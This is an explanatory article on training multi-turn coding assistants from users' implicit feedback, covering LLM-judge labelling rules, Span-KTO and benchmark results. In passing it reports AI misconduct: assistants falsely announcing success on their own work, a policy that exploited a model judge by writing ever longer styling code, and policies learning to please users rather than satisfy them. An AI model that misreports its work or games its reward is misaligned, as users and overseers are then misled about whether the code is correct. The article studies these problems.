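# Learning from user feedback in multi-turn coding assistants: reward signals, noise and the pull towards user approval

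## Coding sessions where only the user can say whether the work is right

Learning from user feedback means training a coding assistant's language model on how people react to the code it writes. A person asks for a feature, looks at the result and replies with a complaint, a pasted error message, another request or occasionally thanks. Developers want to use these replies because much programming work has no other check on the result, but the replies can be misleading because people can be pleased with code that does the wrong thing.

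A coding assistant such as Claude Code or Cursor is a language model with tools for searching and editing a project's files and running commands. The user types a message, and the assistant may make dozens of tool calls before it answers in text. A *round* is one user message and the complete response to it, including tool calls. A *trajectory* is the full record of a session, including its messages, tool calls, results and edits. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 such sessions from open-source developers who had opted into public logging. The sessions contain about 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine calls per message. More than 45% of the calls ran shell commands.

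*SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from recorded sessions, points out that "multi-turn" has two meanings in this field. It can describe an assistant that makes many tool calls to complete one fixed request, or a user who keeps returning with corrections and new demands. Only the second kind of session produces user reactions to learn from.

### How training uses a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a rule for choosing what to write or do next based on the session so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make some choices more probable and others less.

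Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. For each token in an answer, it computes a loss of −log π(token | everything before it), where π is the probability the model assigns to that token. The loss is small when this probability is high and large when it is low, and training reduces the average loss. Plain supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy every example, so someone has to choose the examples well.

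Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself produced. The score is called the *reward*, and it comes from a *verifier*, which can be a test suite, a second model acting as judge, or a user. In the simplest version, the parameters move in the direction R × ∇log P(answer | context). Following the gradient ∇log P makes the answer more probable. The size of the reward R scales the step, and a negative R reverses it. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) used rewards of +1 after a positive reaction from the user, 0 after a neutral one and −0.1 after a negative one. It also multiplied each negative update by the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model first gave it. Log P has no lower bound, so without this factor a penalty could keep changing the parameters long after the model had stopped giving the bad answer.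 The paper also tested filtered fine-tuning, a method halfway between imitation and reinforcement learning, which trains the model to imitate only the answers that got a positive reaction.

These procedures work the same way regardless of why an answer earned its score. If the verifier approves wrong code (a *false positive*), the update makes that code more probable.

### Work that has no oracle

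Some programming tasks come with an *oracle*, a check that does not depend on the user's opinion. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to build one, starting from a bug that a project's maintainer has already fixed. One set of tests must fail on the old code and pass after the fix. Another must pass both before and after, to catch patches that break something else. The model's patch counts as a solution if it passes every test in both sets. These tests still accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones, but the result for a given patch is the same whoever the user is.

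The construction needs an existing solution, but a user in the middle of a working day has no finished fix to test against, and often no complete description of the task. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied 11,579 sessions in code editors and found that developers mostly refine a request as they go. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something. In about 27% of these episodes the assistant had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those misreadings the request had left out something that mattered. In one kind of case, the developer asked for "pagination", meaning pages to click through, and got a page that scrolls endlessly.

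Asking more questions at the start would not always help, because the user's preference may not exist yet. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with users, calls a preference "triggered" if it forms only after the agent raises a relevant fact. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) builds its tasks around constraints that become explicit while the user reviews the work. Some users also change their minds, which Baumann and colleagues identified in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others.

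Judging the work can also depend on taste or on information outside the record. The Qwen Team (2026) notes in *The Verification Horizon* that a web page can run without errors and still look bad or respond wrongly to a click. The team found that the purpose of a code change may depend on offline conversations, a project's habits or a private Slack thread. Without that context, an outsider who reads the record afterwards may struggle to judge the work. In 27% of the episodes in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the log showed a failure but not its cause, most often when the cause lay in project files or program runs missing from the log. Many requests do not ask for code, and a test suite cannot check an explanation. In the *SWE-chat* data, understanding existing code was the most common specific purpose, at 18.2% of messages.

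### Authority on the request, witness to the result

Judging whether code is right means judging both what the user wanted and whether the code does it. The user is the authority on what they wanted. People describe this badly and change their minds, but no test suite or expert reviewer can overrule them on it. Users can also report whether the code does what they wanted, but these reports are less reliable because users have usually seen only part of how the code behaves.

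Users are best at spotting symptoms. Wu and colleagues analysed sessions from a commercial assistant used inside a company, and 53% of the 13,530 that changed code opened with a clear symptom and no view of its cause. The developers in *Programming by Chat* likewise reported symptoms and machine output without diagnosing them, and they often left the checking to the assistant too. Leaving the checking to the assistant matters for training on approval, because a user who writes "great, it works" may only be repeating what the assistant just claimed. Those claims are unreliable. In 22.6% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found in the 20,574 sessions, the assistant had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early, and that figure includes only the false claims that somebody caught.

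The two questions are hard to separate in practice because real users don't sort their messages by question, and a single follow-up can bear on both. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) separates them by using different scenarios. In one, the simulated user only adds requirements and leaves all debugging to the agent, while in another the user also reports what is broken.

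### The reactions that can carry a signal

*Implicit feedback* is a judgement inferred from what the user says or does next, as opposed to a rating somebody asked for. In a coding session it can take these forms:

- Praise. It is rare: the Qwen Team labelled 3.5% of follow-up messages as positive.
- Correction. The labelling instructions in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users from recorded sessions, define this as the person saying that the agent got something wrong, misunderstood, or departed from the request, and wanting it fixed. A question that doubts one of the agent's choices counts too.
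- A pasted error message, or a plain report that something fails.
- Undoing the work, refusing a proposed command, or stopping the agent before it has finished.
- Rewording the same request, which suggests that the assistant misunderstood it the first time.
- Keeping, editing or deleting the code. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code agents produced reached a commit (a saved version of the project). The share was higher, 65.0%, where the agent wrote nearly everything, and they point out that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. An edit is easier to read. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, assume only that the edited text is on average better than the draft, and do not treat it as the best possible answer.
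- Leaving the session.
- Silence about the last result, usually with a new request in its place.

Estimates of how often users object depend heavily on the study. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in roughly 46% of the messages in their Claude Code sessions. *PersonaForge* (2026), which matched messages against a list of correction phrases, found users signalling an error in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. A session contains several messages, so if both studies had used the same definition and population, the share of sessions with an objection ought to be higher than the share of messages. Different users may explain some of the gap, but a phrase list will also miss objections that use none of the listed phrases.

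Tang and colleagues had to leave out developers who silently rejected the output or repaired it by hand, because those reactions don't appear in the record. In 91% of the episodes they did find, the conversation didn't show whether anyone resolved the problem.

### Two forerunners

The idea of treating such reactions as training data came from work on conversation. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) took 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, and labelled each one good or bad by whether the human answered, how long the answer was, or what mood it showed. They trained a classifier to predict the label, then had the chatbot draw 20 candidate replies and send the one with the highest score. The results depended on the signal. When they selected for human answers of 20 words or more, raters preferred the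 chatbot's replies to the original's by 12 percentage points. When they selected for any answer, raters did not prefer the new replies (−1 point), and the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, possibly because provoking people makes them write back. Selecting for joyful answers of at least five words cut that share to 8.5%.

A year later, Chen and colleagues moved from small talk to a task with a right answer, in which a person described abstract shapes and a model had to select them from a set of ten over several exchanges. The original, untuned version of the same model then read the conversations and labelled each action according to what the person said next, and the researchers used these labels to retrain the model that played the game. Over six cycles of play and retraining, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%, although the training used no labels showing which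 selections were correct. But the setting suited the method, because the person knew the targets and could see at a glance whether the model had picked them. In coding, users who know what they want can rarely tell so easily whether the code does it.

### A CSV export, four messages and a late bug

In an invented session, a shop owner in New York asks an assistant to add a CSV export (a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program opens) to the page that lists orders. The assistant writes it and copies each order's date straight from the database, which stores times in UTC, five hours ahead of New York in winter. An order placed at 8 pm on 31 January is therefore exported as 1 February. The owner next asks for a date filter and does not mention the export. The assistant adds the filter, and the owner pastes an error showing that the page crashes if the end date is empty. The assistant fixes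 the crash, and the owner writes "works, thanks". A week later the accountant cannot reconcile January, because the filter has left out the evening orders of the 31st and included those from the evening of New Year's Eve.

The owner's request for a filter is decent evidence that they wanted an export, but very weak evidence that the file's contents were right. The date bug was already in the code by then, and the owner may have glanced at a few midday orders, whose dates were fine, or never have clicked the button. The filter may not even have been an addition, since the owner may have wanted monthly files all along and regarded the first version as incomplete. The prompt that Chen and colleagues gave their labelling model counts moving on as positive, which would give the first round +1. The Qwen Team also lists moving on as implicit approval but tells its labelling model to prefer neutral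 when in doubt, so the round would probably get no reward.

The pasted error is the best evidence about correctness in the whole session, because a program produced it and it depends very little on the owner's judgement. It shows that the code failed on one input, but not which round introduced the fault. A penalty on the second round's response applies equally to the parts that were fine. The only thing we learn from the error about what the owner wanted is that an empty end date should work.

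"Works, thanks" shows that the owner is satisfied and that the crash is gone, at least in the case they tried. In training, it would give the third round a reward of +1, even though the export has wrong dates.

The accountant's discovery may never reach the assistant. If it does, it will probably come up in a new session, and the earlier session's labels will stay unchanged unless someone links the two records. Even then, the complaint might be a poor guide to the cause of the bug. Wu and colleagues use a similar bug, in which exported dates come out a day early because the program converts the time zone twice. Some of their simulated users say only that the export looks off, and others insist that the time zone is fine and blame the template.

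A test that entered an order from 8 pm on 31 January and checked for that date in the file would have caught the owner's bug. But somebody first had to decide that dates should follow the shop's local time, since a firm with customers on three continents might well prefer UTC. Only the owner could decide that, and nobody asked. Once that is decided, running the code shows whether the dates are right, regardless of whether the owner is satisfied.

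### Three criteria for a verifier

The Qwen Team proposes judging any verifier on three properties. *Scalability* is whether it can supply as much signal as training needs without using too many resources. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's true intent the signal reflects. *Robustness* is whether its verdicts stay reliable on varied and adversarial inputs, and as the model being trained gets better at raising its score. The team says most verifiers have two of the three. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of the user's intent. Model judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are never enough of them.

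The team considers users the most faithful verifiers because they know what they intended, and relatively robust ones because they judge the work by whether it is actually useful. With a large user base, their reactions also cost almost nothing to collect. In theory, user feedback therefore comes close to meeting all three criteria for a verifier.

The shop owner's case casts doubt on the first two claims. The owner certainly wanted correct dates, but "works, thanks" did not reflect whether the dates were right, so a reaction is faithful to what the user intended only as far as the user has checked the work. The argument for robustness assumes that people have used the code before they judge it, but the owner judged it within minutes, and the export was not used for its real purpose until the accounts were due.

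## The case for treating the user as the verifier, and how replies become labels

The Qwen Team acknowledges that users sometimes approve broken code, and its labelling instructions include an example. It argues for treating users as verifiers by comparing them with the other verifiers a developer could train on. Training with tests is limited to tasks that tests can check, so researchers rewrite requests to fit a test suite, discard the ones that won't fit, or score only part of the work. As a result, the model practises on tasks unlike the ones people bring to it.

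Another option is a *reward model*, which learns from past reactions to predict how a user would score a new answer. Once trained, it can score any number of trajectories with very little compute. The team rejects it because users' wishes are too varied and too loosely stated for a fixed model to capture in full. Training searches for answers that score well, so a stronger policy gets better at finding answers that score well but aren't what users want. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The team saw it in a separate experiment, where a model scored web pages from screenshots and source code. The policy learned to write ever longer styling code and scripts because these raised its score.

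A real reply is harder to exploit. It comes from the person who asked for the work and has to use it, and it concerns one answer in one project. The developer doesn't have to list everything that could go wrong in advance, because users will complain about some problems nobody thought of. Users also keep replying as the model changes, so each version can learn from reactions to its own mistakes. Such data is *on-policy*, meaning that the answers come from the version of the model being trained. The team calls this loop a data flywheel, but concedes that developers still mostly mine old logs, which show the mistakes of whichever model was running at the time.

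Training needs labels, but users reply in text, so a model still has to convert each reply into a label. This is easier than a reward model's task, because the labelling model only has to identify what a user expressed about an answer they received, whereas a reward model has to predict how people would react to answers nobody has seen. With logged conversations, the policy also can't try thousands of answers on the labelling model until one scores well. That protection is weaker once each new version goes back to real users, because the policy can then learn what pleases them.

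### What a complaint adds

The argument also assumes that replies contain something a strong model couldn't have worked out alone. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found reason to doubt this. For chatbot conversations in which a user had complained, they had a stronger model write two new answers, one with the complaint included and one from the original request alone. In one dataset, a reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint in only 19% of comparisons. This rose to 48% when the reward model was also given the complaint.

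Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the comparison is flawed and that the feedback is useful. They planted faults in good answers to 500 hard questions, many of them about software. One kind of fault was a missing essential detail, such as the condition that limits a database deletion to inactive users. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a message explaining what to fix. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the faults without the message and 95.6% with it. For problems that real users had complained about, the message raised Gemini's repair rate from 70% to 89% and the much smaller Qwen3-8B's from 26% to 53%.

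A third model judged whether each repair had worked. On the planted faults, its judgements agreed well with human checkers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). On the real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, so those gains are rough estimates. The results on planted faults are the better evidence, and they support the Qwen Team's assumption, at least for complaints that say what to fix.

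Vaguer messages helped less. When the message named the problem but not the solution, Gemini's repair rate rose by about 6 points instead of 9, and when it said only that something was wrong, the rate rose by about 3. A "negative" label carries about as much information as that last message. The shop owner's accountant could have reported that evening orders had landed on the wrong day, and a label of −1 would lose nearly all of that. But the experiment tested revisions to individual answers, not training, so it doesn't show how much a training run would lose by using only the label.

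### Seven fields for every message

The Qwen Team's conversations come from senior software engineers at its own company, who used a coding assistant in their daily work. Before labelling, the team strips out the assistant's reasoning traces, the system prompts (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) and long tool outputs. This leaves the user's own words, the assistant's text and short summaries of its tool calls. An *LLM judge*, meaning a language model that labels or scores text, then reads the whole conversation. The judge here is Qwen 3.6 Plus, and it fills in seven fields for each user message:

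- *Polarity*: whether the user expressed a positive, negative or neutral view of the assistant's previous response.
- Confidence: high, medium or low. High means that virtually no other reading is reasonable.
- Signal type: explicit if the user wrote evaluative words, behavioural if the judge inferred the view from an action such as restating the request, and structural if it shows only across several messages, for instance in ever shorter replies.
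- Reason for rejection, for negative messages only: faulty execution, misunderstanding, omission, doing more than the user asked, inefficiency, or poor communication. If several apply, the judge takes whichever comes first in that order.
- Contrastive pair: yes, if the user rejected something, the assistant corrected it, and the user accepted the correction or at least stopped objecting. Training can then use the two versions as an example of worse and better.
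- Fairness: whether the user's verdict matches what the assistant actually did, in the eyes of an objective third party.
- Reasoning: one to three sentences that cite the user's own words.

The judge also rates the outcome of the trajectory as a whole.

The highest-ranking rule keeps polarity and fairness separate. Polarity records only what the user expressed, and any disagreement from the judge goes in the fairness field. If the judge writes "objectively" or "in reality" while deciding polarity, it must start that decision again. This rule keeps the user as the verifier. If the judge marked an answer down for a bug the user had missed, the label would record the judge's assessment instead of the user's, and training would again rely on a model's scores.

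The judge treats each user message as feedback on the response before it. The opening message must be marked neutral because no response precedes it. The last response in a trajectory gets no feedback because the user doesn't reply to it. In a dataset where half the conversations end within three rounds, this leaves a large share of responses without feedback.

### Replies with two possible readings

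The judge marks "okay" as positive only if the user goes on to use the previous result. If the user starts a new task, asks for a modification or says nothing more, the judge marks it neutral, because people also say "okay" just to move a conversation along.

A pasted stack trace, the report that a program prints when it crashes, gets a negative label if the error appeared when the user ran the assistant's solution, even if the user doesn't complain. The label is neutral if the assistant had asked for the error message, or if something else clearly caused the error, such as a network outage. If the user was following the assistant's instructions and the cause is uncertain, the judge has to assume that the assistant was at fault.

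A message that mixes praise and blame is labelled negative, as when a user likes the formatting but says the sorting is wrong. If the words after "but" only add a requirement, the message is labelled positive. Rhetorical questions count as complaints, so "Did you forget the database index?" is labelled negative.

Changed requests are harder to label, and the instructions for them partly conflict. A change of mind is neutral if the user announces it without any sign of annoyance, and negative if the user rejects something the assistant has already built. In one worked example, the assistant has built a token-based login, and the user, who never specified a method, tells it to use sessions instead. The correct label is neutral. Yet "I don't want tokens, I want sessions" would be labelled negative under the rule for rejected solutions, though the user who wrote it might be no less satisfied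 than the first. Another rule treats any message of the form "Help me change..." as an implied rejection, while another example labels a request to change a "remember me" option to automatic login as neutral. A judge could therefore defend either a neutral or a negative label for many ordinary edits.

### The CSV session under these rules

The shop owner's four messages would probably get these labels:

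| Owner's message | Response it evaluates | Polarity | Confidence | Signal type | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a CSV export | none | neutral | not applicable | not applicable | none |
| Asks for a date filter | the export | neutral | medium | behavioural | fair |
| Pastes the crash error | the filter | negative | high | behavioural | faulty execution, contrastive pair, fair |
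| "works, thanks" | the crash fix | positive | high | explicit | probably fair |

The first response, which introduced the wrong dates, gets a neutral label because the owner asked for something new without evaluating or referring to the export. A slightly different request could have earned that response a positive label despite the wrong dates. If the owner had asked for a filter on the "order date" column that the assistant had just created, the judge could have treated this as building on the assistant's output, which counts as acceptance.

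The contrastive pair is sound because one version of the filter crashes on an empty end date and the other doesn't. Both versions use the wrong time zone, so training on the comparison neither rewards nor penalizes that error.

The final praise is correct if it covers only the crash fix, but wrong if it covers the finished export. To recognise the error, the judge would need to know that the database stores times in UTC and that the shop is in New York. The use of UTC may have appeared only in a tool output that the team strips out, and the owner may never have mentioned the shop's location.

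Other projects would label the same session differently. The clearest case is the owner's request for a date filter, which Chen and colleagues' rules would count as approval of the export. Liu and colleagues treat a request to label the y-axis of a plot as a sign that the first plot fell short, so by their standard the filter request could be negative. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from coding conversations, counts a request for clarification as negative if it suggests that the previous answer failed. Under the Qwen Team's instructions, a plain question about the meaning of a field in the assistant's output is neutral. A label such as "negative" therefore has no fixed meaning across datasets, and differences between two datasets may mostly reflect their labelling rules.

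### Half a million labels

The finished dataset has 125,528 trajectories and 535,737 labelled rounds. Excluding opening messages, 76.6% of the labels are neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. If the total includes one opening message per trajectory, these percentages amount to roughly 82,000 complaints and 14,400 approvals. Complaints are also easier to classify than neutral messages. The judge was highly confident about 81.8% of complaints, but only 18.7% of neutral messages.

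Among the complaints, 56.6% concern faulty execution, 21.1% misunderstanding, 8.9% omissions, 6.3% unrequested actions, 4.9% inefficiency and 2.1% communication. The share for faulty execution may be somewhat high, because the order of priority assigns every tie involving faulty execution to that category. The judge also has to guess a fair amount, because users often report a symptom without a cause, as Wu and colleagues found. For example, a user who writes only that a page is still wrong hasn't said whether the assistant misread the request or made a mistake in carrying it out.

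The positive labels often have little connection to whether the code works. The team prints eight examples, and in five of them the user is approving a plan or a list of suggestions, as in "Option one is feasible, implement it". Only two mention that anything ran or passed a check. Eight examples are too few to estimate how common this is in the whole dataset, but they show that "positive" includes approval given before the assistant had written the code.

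The team extracts 9,253 contrastive pairs from this data, along with 79,105 complaints that the judge considered both fair and highly certain. The second number is hard to reconcile with the percentages, which imply about 67,000 such complaints if the total of 535,737 includes the opening messages and about 87,000 if it doesn't. At least one of the figures must use a definition that the team doesn't give.

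To check label quality, the team compares the labels for single rounds with those for whole trajectories. The judge rated 32.6% of trajectories a full success, 57.8% a partial success and 8.6% a failure, and in 1.0% the user gave up. On average, 60.8% of rounds were negative in failed trajectories, against 7.6% in successful ones. The team regards this as cross-validation, but one judge produced both sets of labels in a single answer, and the output format has it rate the trajectory first. If the judge misread a conversation, both sets of labels would tend to reflect the same mistake. The comparison therefore shows that the labels are consistent with each other, but it is only weak evidence that they are correct.

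The choice of users also favours the method. The team values feedback from senior engineers because they can recognise a bad database design and explain what is wrong with it. But the team's argument about cost relies on a vast user base, and most people in a user base that large are not senior engineers.

### Can the judge recognise mistaken praise?

In one of the team's worked examples, the assistant writes a function that calls itself and never stops. The user looks only at the function's first line, writes that it looks fine and moves on. The correct labels for the user's reply are positive and unfair. The team calls this a dangerous sample and forbids its use as a positive example, so the fairness field is the main protection against training on approval of buggy code.

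The team reports that the judge found 98.9% of users' evaluations reasonable, and concludes that the feedback is reliable. But a judge that agreed with nearly everyone would produce the same figure. It is also unclear whether the percentage includes neutral messages, which usually get the label "reasonable" in the worked examples. If it does, about three quarters of the messages counted contain no evaluation.

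The team reports that about 0.8% of complaints were unfair but gives no separate figure for praise. The overall figure sets only a loose limit on how much praise was undeserved. If it includes neutral messages, some 4,500 labels were something other than "reasonable", and after subtracting the unfair complaints, up to about a quarter of all praise could have been undeserved. If it excludes them, the limit is about 3%. Both limits cover only the cases that the judge noticed.

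The judge can only detect what is evident from the text it reads. It doesn't run the code, and it may not even see the code if the assistant wrote it with an editing tool, since only a summary of the tool call remains. The Qwen Team had a similar problem with another judge it built to assess whole software projects. That judge often read the code without running any tests, and passed code that looked plausible but was wrong.

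In tests on short pieces of code, LLM judges have both rejected correct solutions and approved buggy ones. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the request. The models had no tests to run. They often rejected correct code and accepted some of the buggy code, and they made more misjudgements when asked to explain their verdict and propose a fix. A judge that often rejects correct code would side too readily with users who complain. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) traces 37% of the wrongly approved cases to bugs the judge overlooked, such as a missing check for empty values that the task had explicitly required.

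The Qwen judge is newer than several of the models in these studies, and it reads whole conversations. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of LLM judges in software engineering, notes that their decisions are sensitive to the choice of model, task format and prompt wording. The published error rates therefore can't replace measuring this judge's own error rate.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a reason to expect more trouble with praise than with complaints. They selected cases in which a model fixed the fault with the user's feedback but failed without it, then had a judge compare the two versions. On real complaints, the judge preferred the version that fixed the problem in only 34% to 54% of cases, depending on which model had written the repairs. These percentages somewhat understate the judge's accuracy, because a tie counted as an error and the selection relied on the check that had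 agreed poorly with humans.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on the planted faults, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The model chose correctly in 87.7% of the cases where it could repair the fault unaided, but in only 72.2% of those where it had needed feedback.

The fairness judge can use a user's complaint to work out where to look for a fault. When a user mistakenly praises an answer, the judge has to find the bug from a shortened transcript without that clue, and the user's approval wrongly suggests that the answer is correct. A developer who filters praise by the fairness label is also relying on a model to decide which answers are good, which treating the user as the verifier was supposed to avoid. Without the filter, all the mistaken praise goes into training.

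The damage is limited because approvals make up only about 15% of the labels that express a view, and the rest are complaints, which usually mean that somebody saw something go wrong.

Polarity should be easier to label correctly than fairness, since the evidence is in the user's message. Human annotators in the study by Liu and colleagues agreed fairly well when they sorted messages into positive, negative and no feedback, with a kappa of 0.74. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, matched the human labels for only 55.4% of messages when it labelled entire conversations. A current model would presumably do better, but its labels still need to be checked against human ones. Baumann and colleagues compared several models and prompt wordings with labels from human experts before choosing one to identify pushback.

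The Qwen Team compared its web-page judge with human ratings, but reports no such comparison of polarity or fairness for the judge that reads users' replies. Training on the reply judge's labels improved results on benchmarks with tests, so the labels carry some signal, but the improvement doesn't show how many approvals were mistaken. Engineers could estimate that number by running the code behind a few hundred randomly chosen positive labels.

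## Training a model on labelled replies

Once the judge has labelled a reply, a training method uses the label to update the model's parameters. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) extracted more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from ordinary chats and trained models on them. Coding sessions are harder to learn from, because one response may contain dozens of tool calls and the user seldom says which of them went wrong. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team compared three methods for such sessions. In the team's data, every token of a response carries the label of the user's next message. In the shop owner's session, the whole export response would be labelled neutral, the filter response negative and the crash fix positive.

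### Imitation with different weights

The baseline is plain supervised fine-tuning. It ignores the labels and trains the model to imitate every response in the logs, including those that users rejected.

The second method multiplies each token's loss by a weight, which is 1.2 in approved responses, 1.0 in neutral ones and 0.8 in rejected ones. If the model gives a token a probability of one half, its unweighted loss is 0.69. The weighted loss is 0.83 if the user approved the response and 0.55 if the user rejected it. Both losses fall as the token becomes more probable, so training still makes the model more likely to write the rejected response, though the gradient is two-thirds as large as it would be if the user had approved. Even a weight of zero would only remove rejected responses from training, without teaching the model to avoid them.

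A negative weight would teach the model to avoid them, but the penalty could again grow without limit, a problem Chen and colleagues had to correct for. The third method, Span-KTO, avoids this with a loss that levels off.

### KTO: learning from one answer at a time

Preference learning trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Common methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) need two answers to the same request and a judgement of which is better. Coding sessions rarely provide such pairs, because the user normally sees only one answer.

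Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only single answers marked desirable or undesirable. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge an outcome by whether it is a gain or a loss from some reference point, and they are less sensitive to further changes the farther they are from that point.

KTO compares the model in training with a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy from before training. The reward of an answer is r = log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the two models give it. r starts at zero for every answer and becomes positive if training makes the answer more probable, or negative if less probable.

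KTO subtracts a reference point z from r, where z estimates how far the new model has drifted from the old one across answers in general. It then applies the logistic function σ, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A desirable answer has the value λ_D × σ(β(r − z)) and an undesirable one has the value λ_U × σ(β(z − r)). Training adjusts the model to raise these values. The multipliers λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of answer counts, and β sets how soon the curve flattens.

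Ethayarajh and colleagues split the pairs in existing preference datasets into separate good and bad answers. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. To check whether KTO's results depended on the pairs, they also trained on only one answer per request, and KTO still outperformed DPO with 72% less data. The advantage varied by subject. In one comparison, KTO scored 53.5% on school mathematics problems and DPO scored 40.0%, but on short programming problems KTO scored 30.9% and DPO scored 30.1%.

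### Cutting a session into spans

A whole session is too coarse a unit for KTO, because a user may approve one response and reject the next. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had already applied KTO to the individual steps of mathematical solutions. A model judged each step, and a program compared the final answer with the known one. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-level problems, rose from 53.4% to 63.2%. Span-KTO uses larger units and has no equivalent of the program that checked the final answer.

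A *span* in Span-KTO is one complete response with a positive or negative label, so it may be thousands of tokens long. Its reward adds up the change in log-probability over all its tokens:

```
r(S) = sum over tokens in S of
       [ log π(token | everything before it)
         − log π_ref(token | everything before it) ]
```

The reference point is a moving average, which the team updates after each batch of training examples:

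```
z ← α × z + (1 − α) × (average r of the spans in the batch)
```

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly z moves. With α at 0.9, a z of 5 and a batch average of 15 would give a new z of 6. In the original KTO, the estimate of z can't fall below zero. Here it probably does, because about 85% of the spans are negative and training pushes their rewards down. A rejected response's reward then has to fall below the average span's reward before its penalty starts to fade. With z fixed at zero, the penalty would start to fade as soon as the response became less probable than it was before training.

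The loss of a span depends on its label and on the gap a = r(S) − z:

```
positive span:  −λ_w × σ(β × a)
negative span:  −λ_l × σ(−β × a)
```

The team averages these losses over all spans, then adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log π, averaged over the tokens of neutral responses. The model therefore learns to imitate neutral responses, which make up about three quarters of the data, just as it would in plain fine-tuning. The labelling rules don't count moving on as approval, but the model still learns to reproduce the response the user moved on from. The shop owner's export has a neutral label, so the model is trained to copy the code with the wrong dates.

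### One span in numbers

As an example, suppose a span has a reward of 20 and the reference point is 5, with β set to 0.01 and both λ coefficients set to 1. A reward of 20 means that the model being trained is about 485 million times as likely as the reference model to produce the whole response. For a 2,000-token response, raising each token's probability by about 1% is enough to produce this ratio.

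The gap is 15, and multiplying by β gives 0.15. If the user approved the response, the loss is −σ(0.15), or about −0.537. If the user rejected it, the loss is −σ(−0.15), or about −0.463. The slope with respect to the reward has the same size in both cases, 0.01 × 0.537 × 0.463, or roughly 0.0025. It is negative for an approved response and positive for a rejected one, so the label alone determines whether training raises or lowers the reward, while the reference point affects only the size of the step.

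Every token in the span gets the same multiplier, so the penalty for the shop owner's filter also applies to the steps where the assistant found and read the right files.

The small β probably has to do with the length of the spans. Over a long response, tiny changes in each token can add up to a gap of 100. At β = 0.1, the default Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, the slope of the curve there is almost zero, so the span would hardly affect training. At β = 0.01, the slope is still about 79% of its maximum.

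Ethayarajh and colleagues see this flattening as some protection against wrong labels. If a bad answer is labelled "desirable" but the model has already learned from other examples to avoid such answers, r is strongly negative and the wrong label has little effect. The protection can't work at the start of training, when every reward is zero and every span is near the steepest part of the curve. It also depends on most similar answers being labelled correctly. If most shop owners overlook shifted dates, the model will have few examples from which to learn to avoid them, and the wrong labels will keep their full effect.

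### Scores on five benchmarks

The team tested the trained models on three versions of SWE-bench, in which a model repairs a real software project and tests check whether the repair works. The team also used Aone-bench, an internal software engineering benchmark, and OctoBench, which measures how well an assistant follows the instructions of the software that runs it.

| Benchmark | Plain fine-tuning | Weighted fine-tuning | Span-KTO |
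|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 55.2% | 59.8% |
| Average of SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual | 41.8% | 44.4% | 47.8% |
| Aone-bench | 14.8% | in between | 28.1% |
| OctoBench | 62.3% | 67.0% | 67.4% |

Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks and nearly doubled the baseline's score on Aone-bench. The training sessions came from engineers at the same company, so Aone-bench may closely resemble them. But plain fine-tuning used the same sessions, so that resemblance alone can't explain why Span-KTO did better.

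The team cites weighting's one-point gain on SWE-bench Verified as a sign that it falls far short of Span-KTO. Weighting looks better on average, with a gain of 2.6 points over the baseline compared with 6.0 for Span-KTO. On OctoBench, it achieved nearly all of Span-KTO's improvement.

These gains are the best evidence so far that users' replies carry information about correctness. SWE-bench scores don't depend on user approval, so if the labels recorded only whether users were in a good mood, training on them should not help a model pass more tests.

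### Why did penalizing rejected work help?

The team also varied the weight on rejected responses. The average score on the three SWE-bench versions was 37.2% with a weight of 0, 35.1% with 0.5, 44.4% with 0.8 and 41.8% with 1. The team treats a weight of 1 as plain fine-tuning. Discarding entire sessions that failed or that the user abandoned brought no significant gain.

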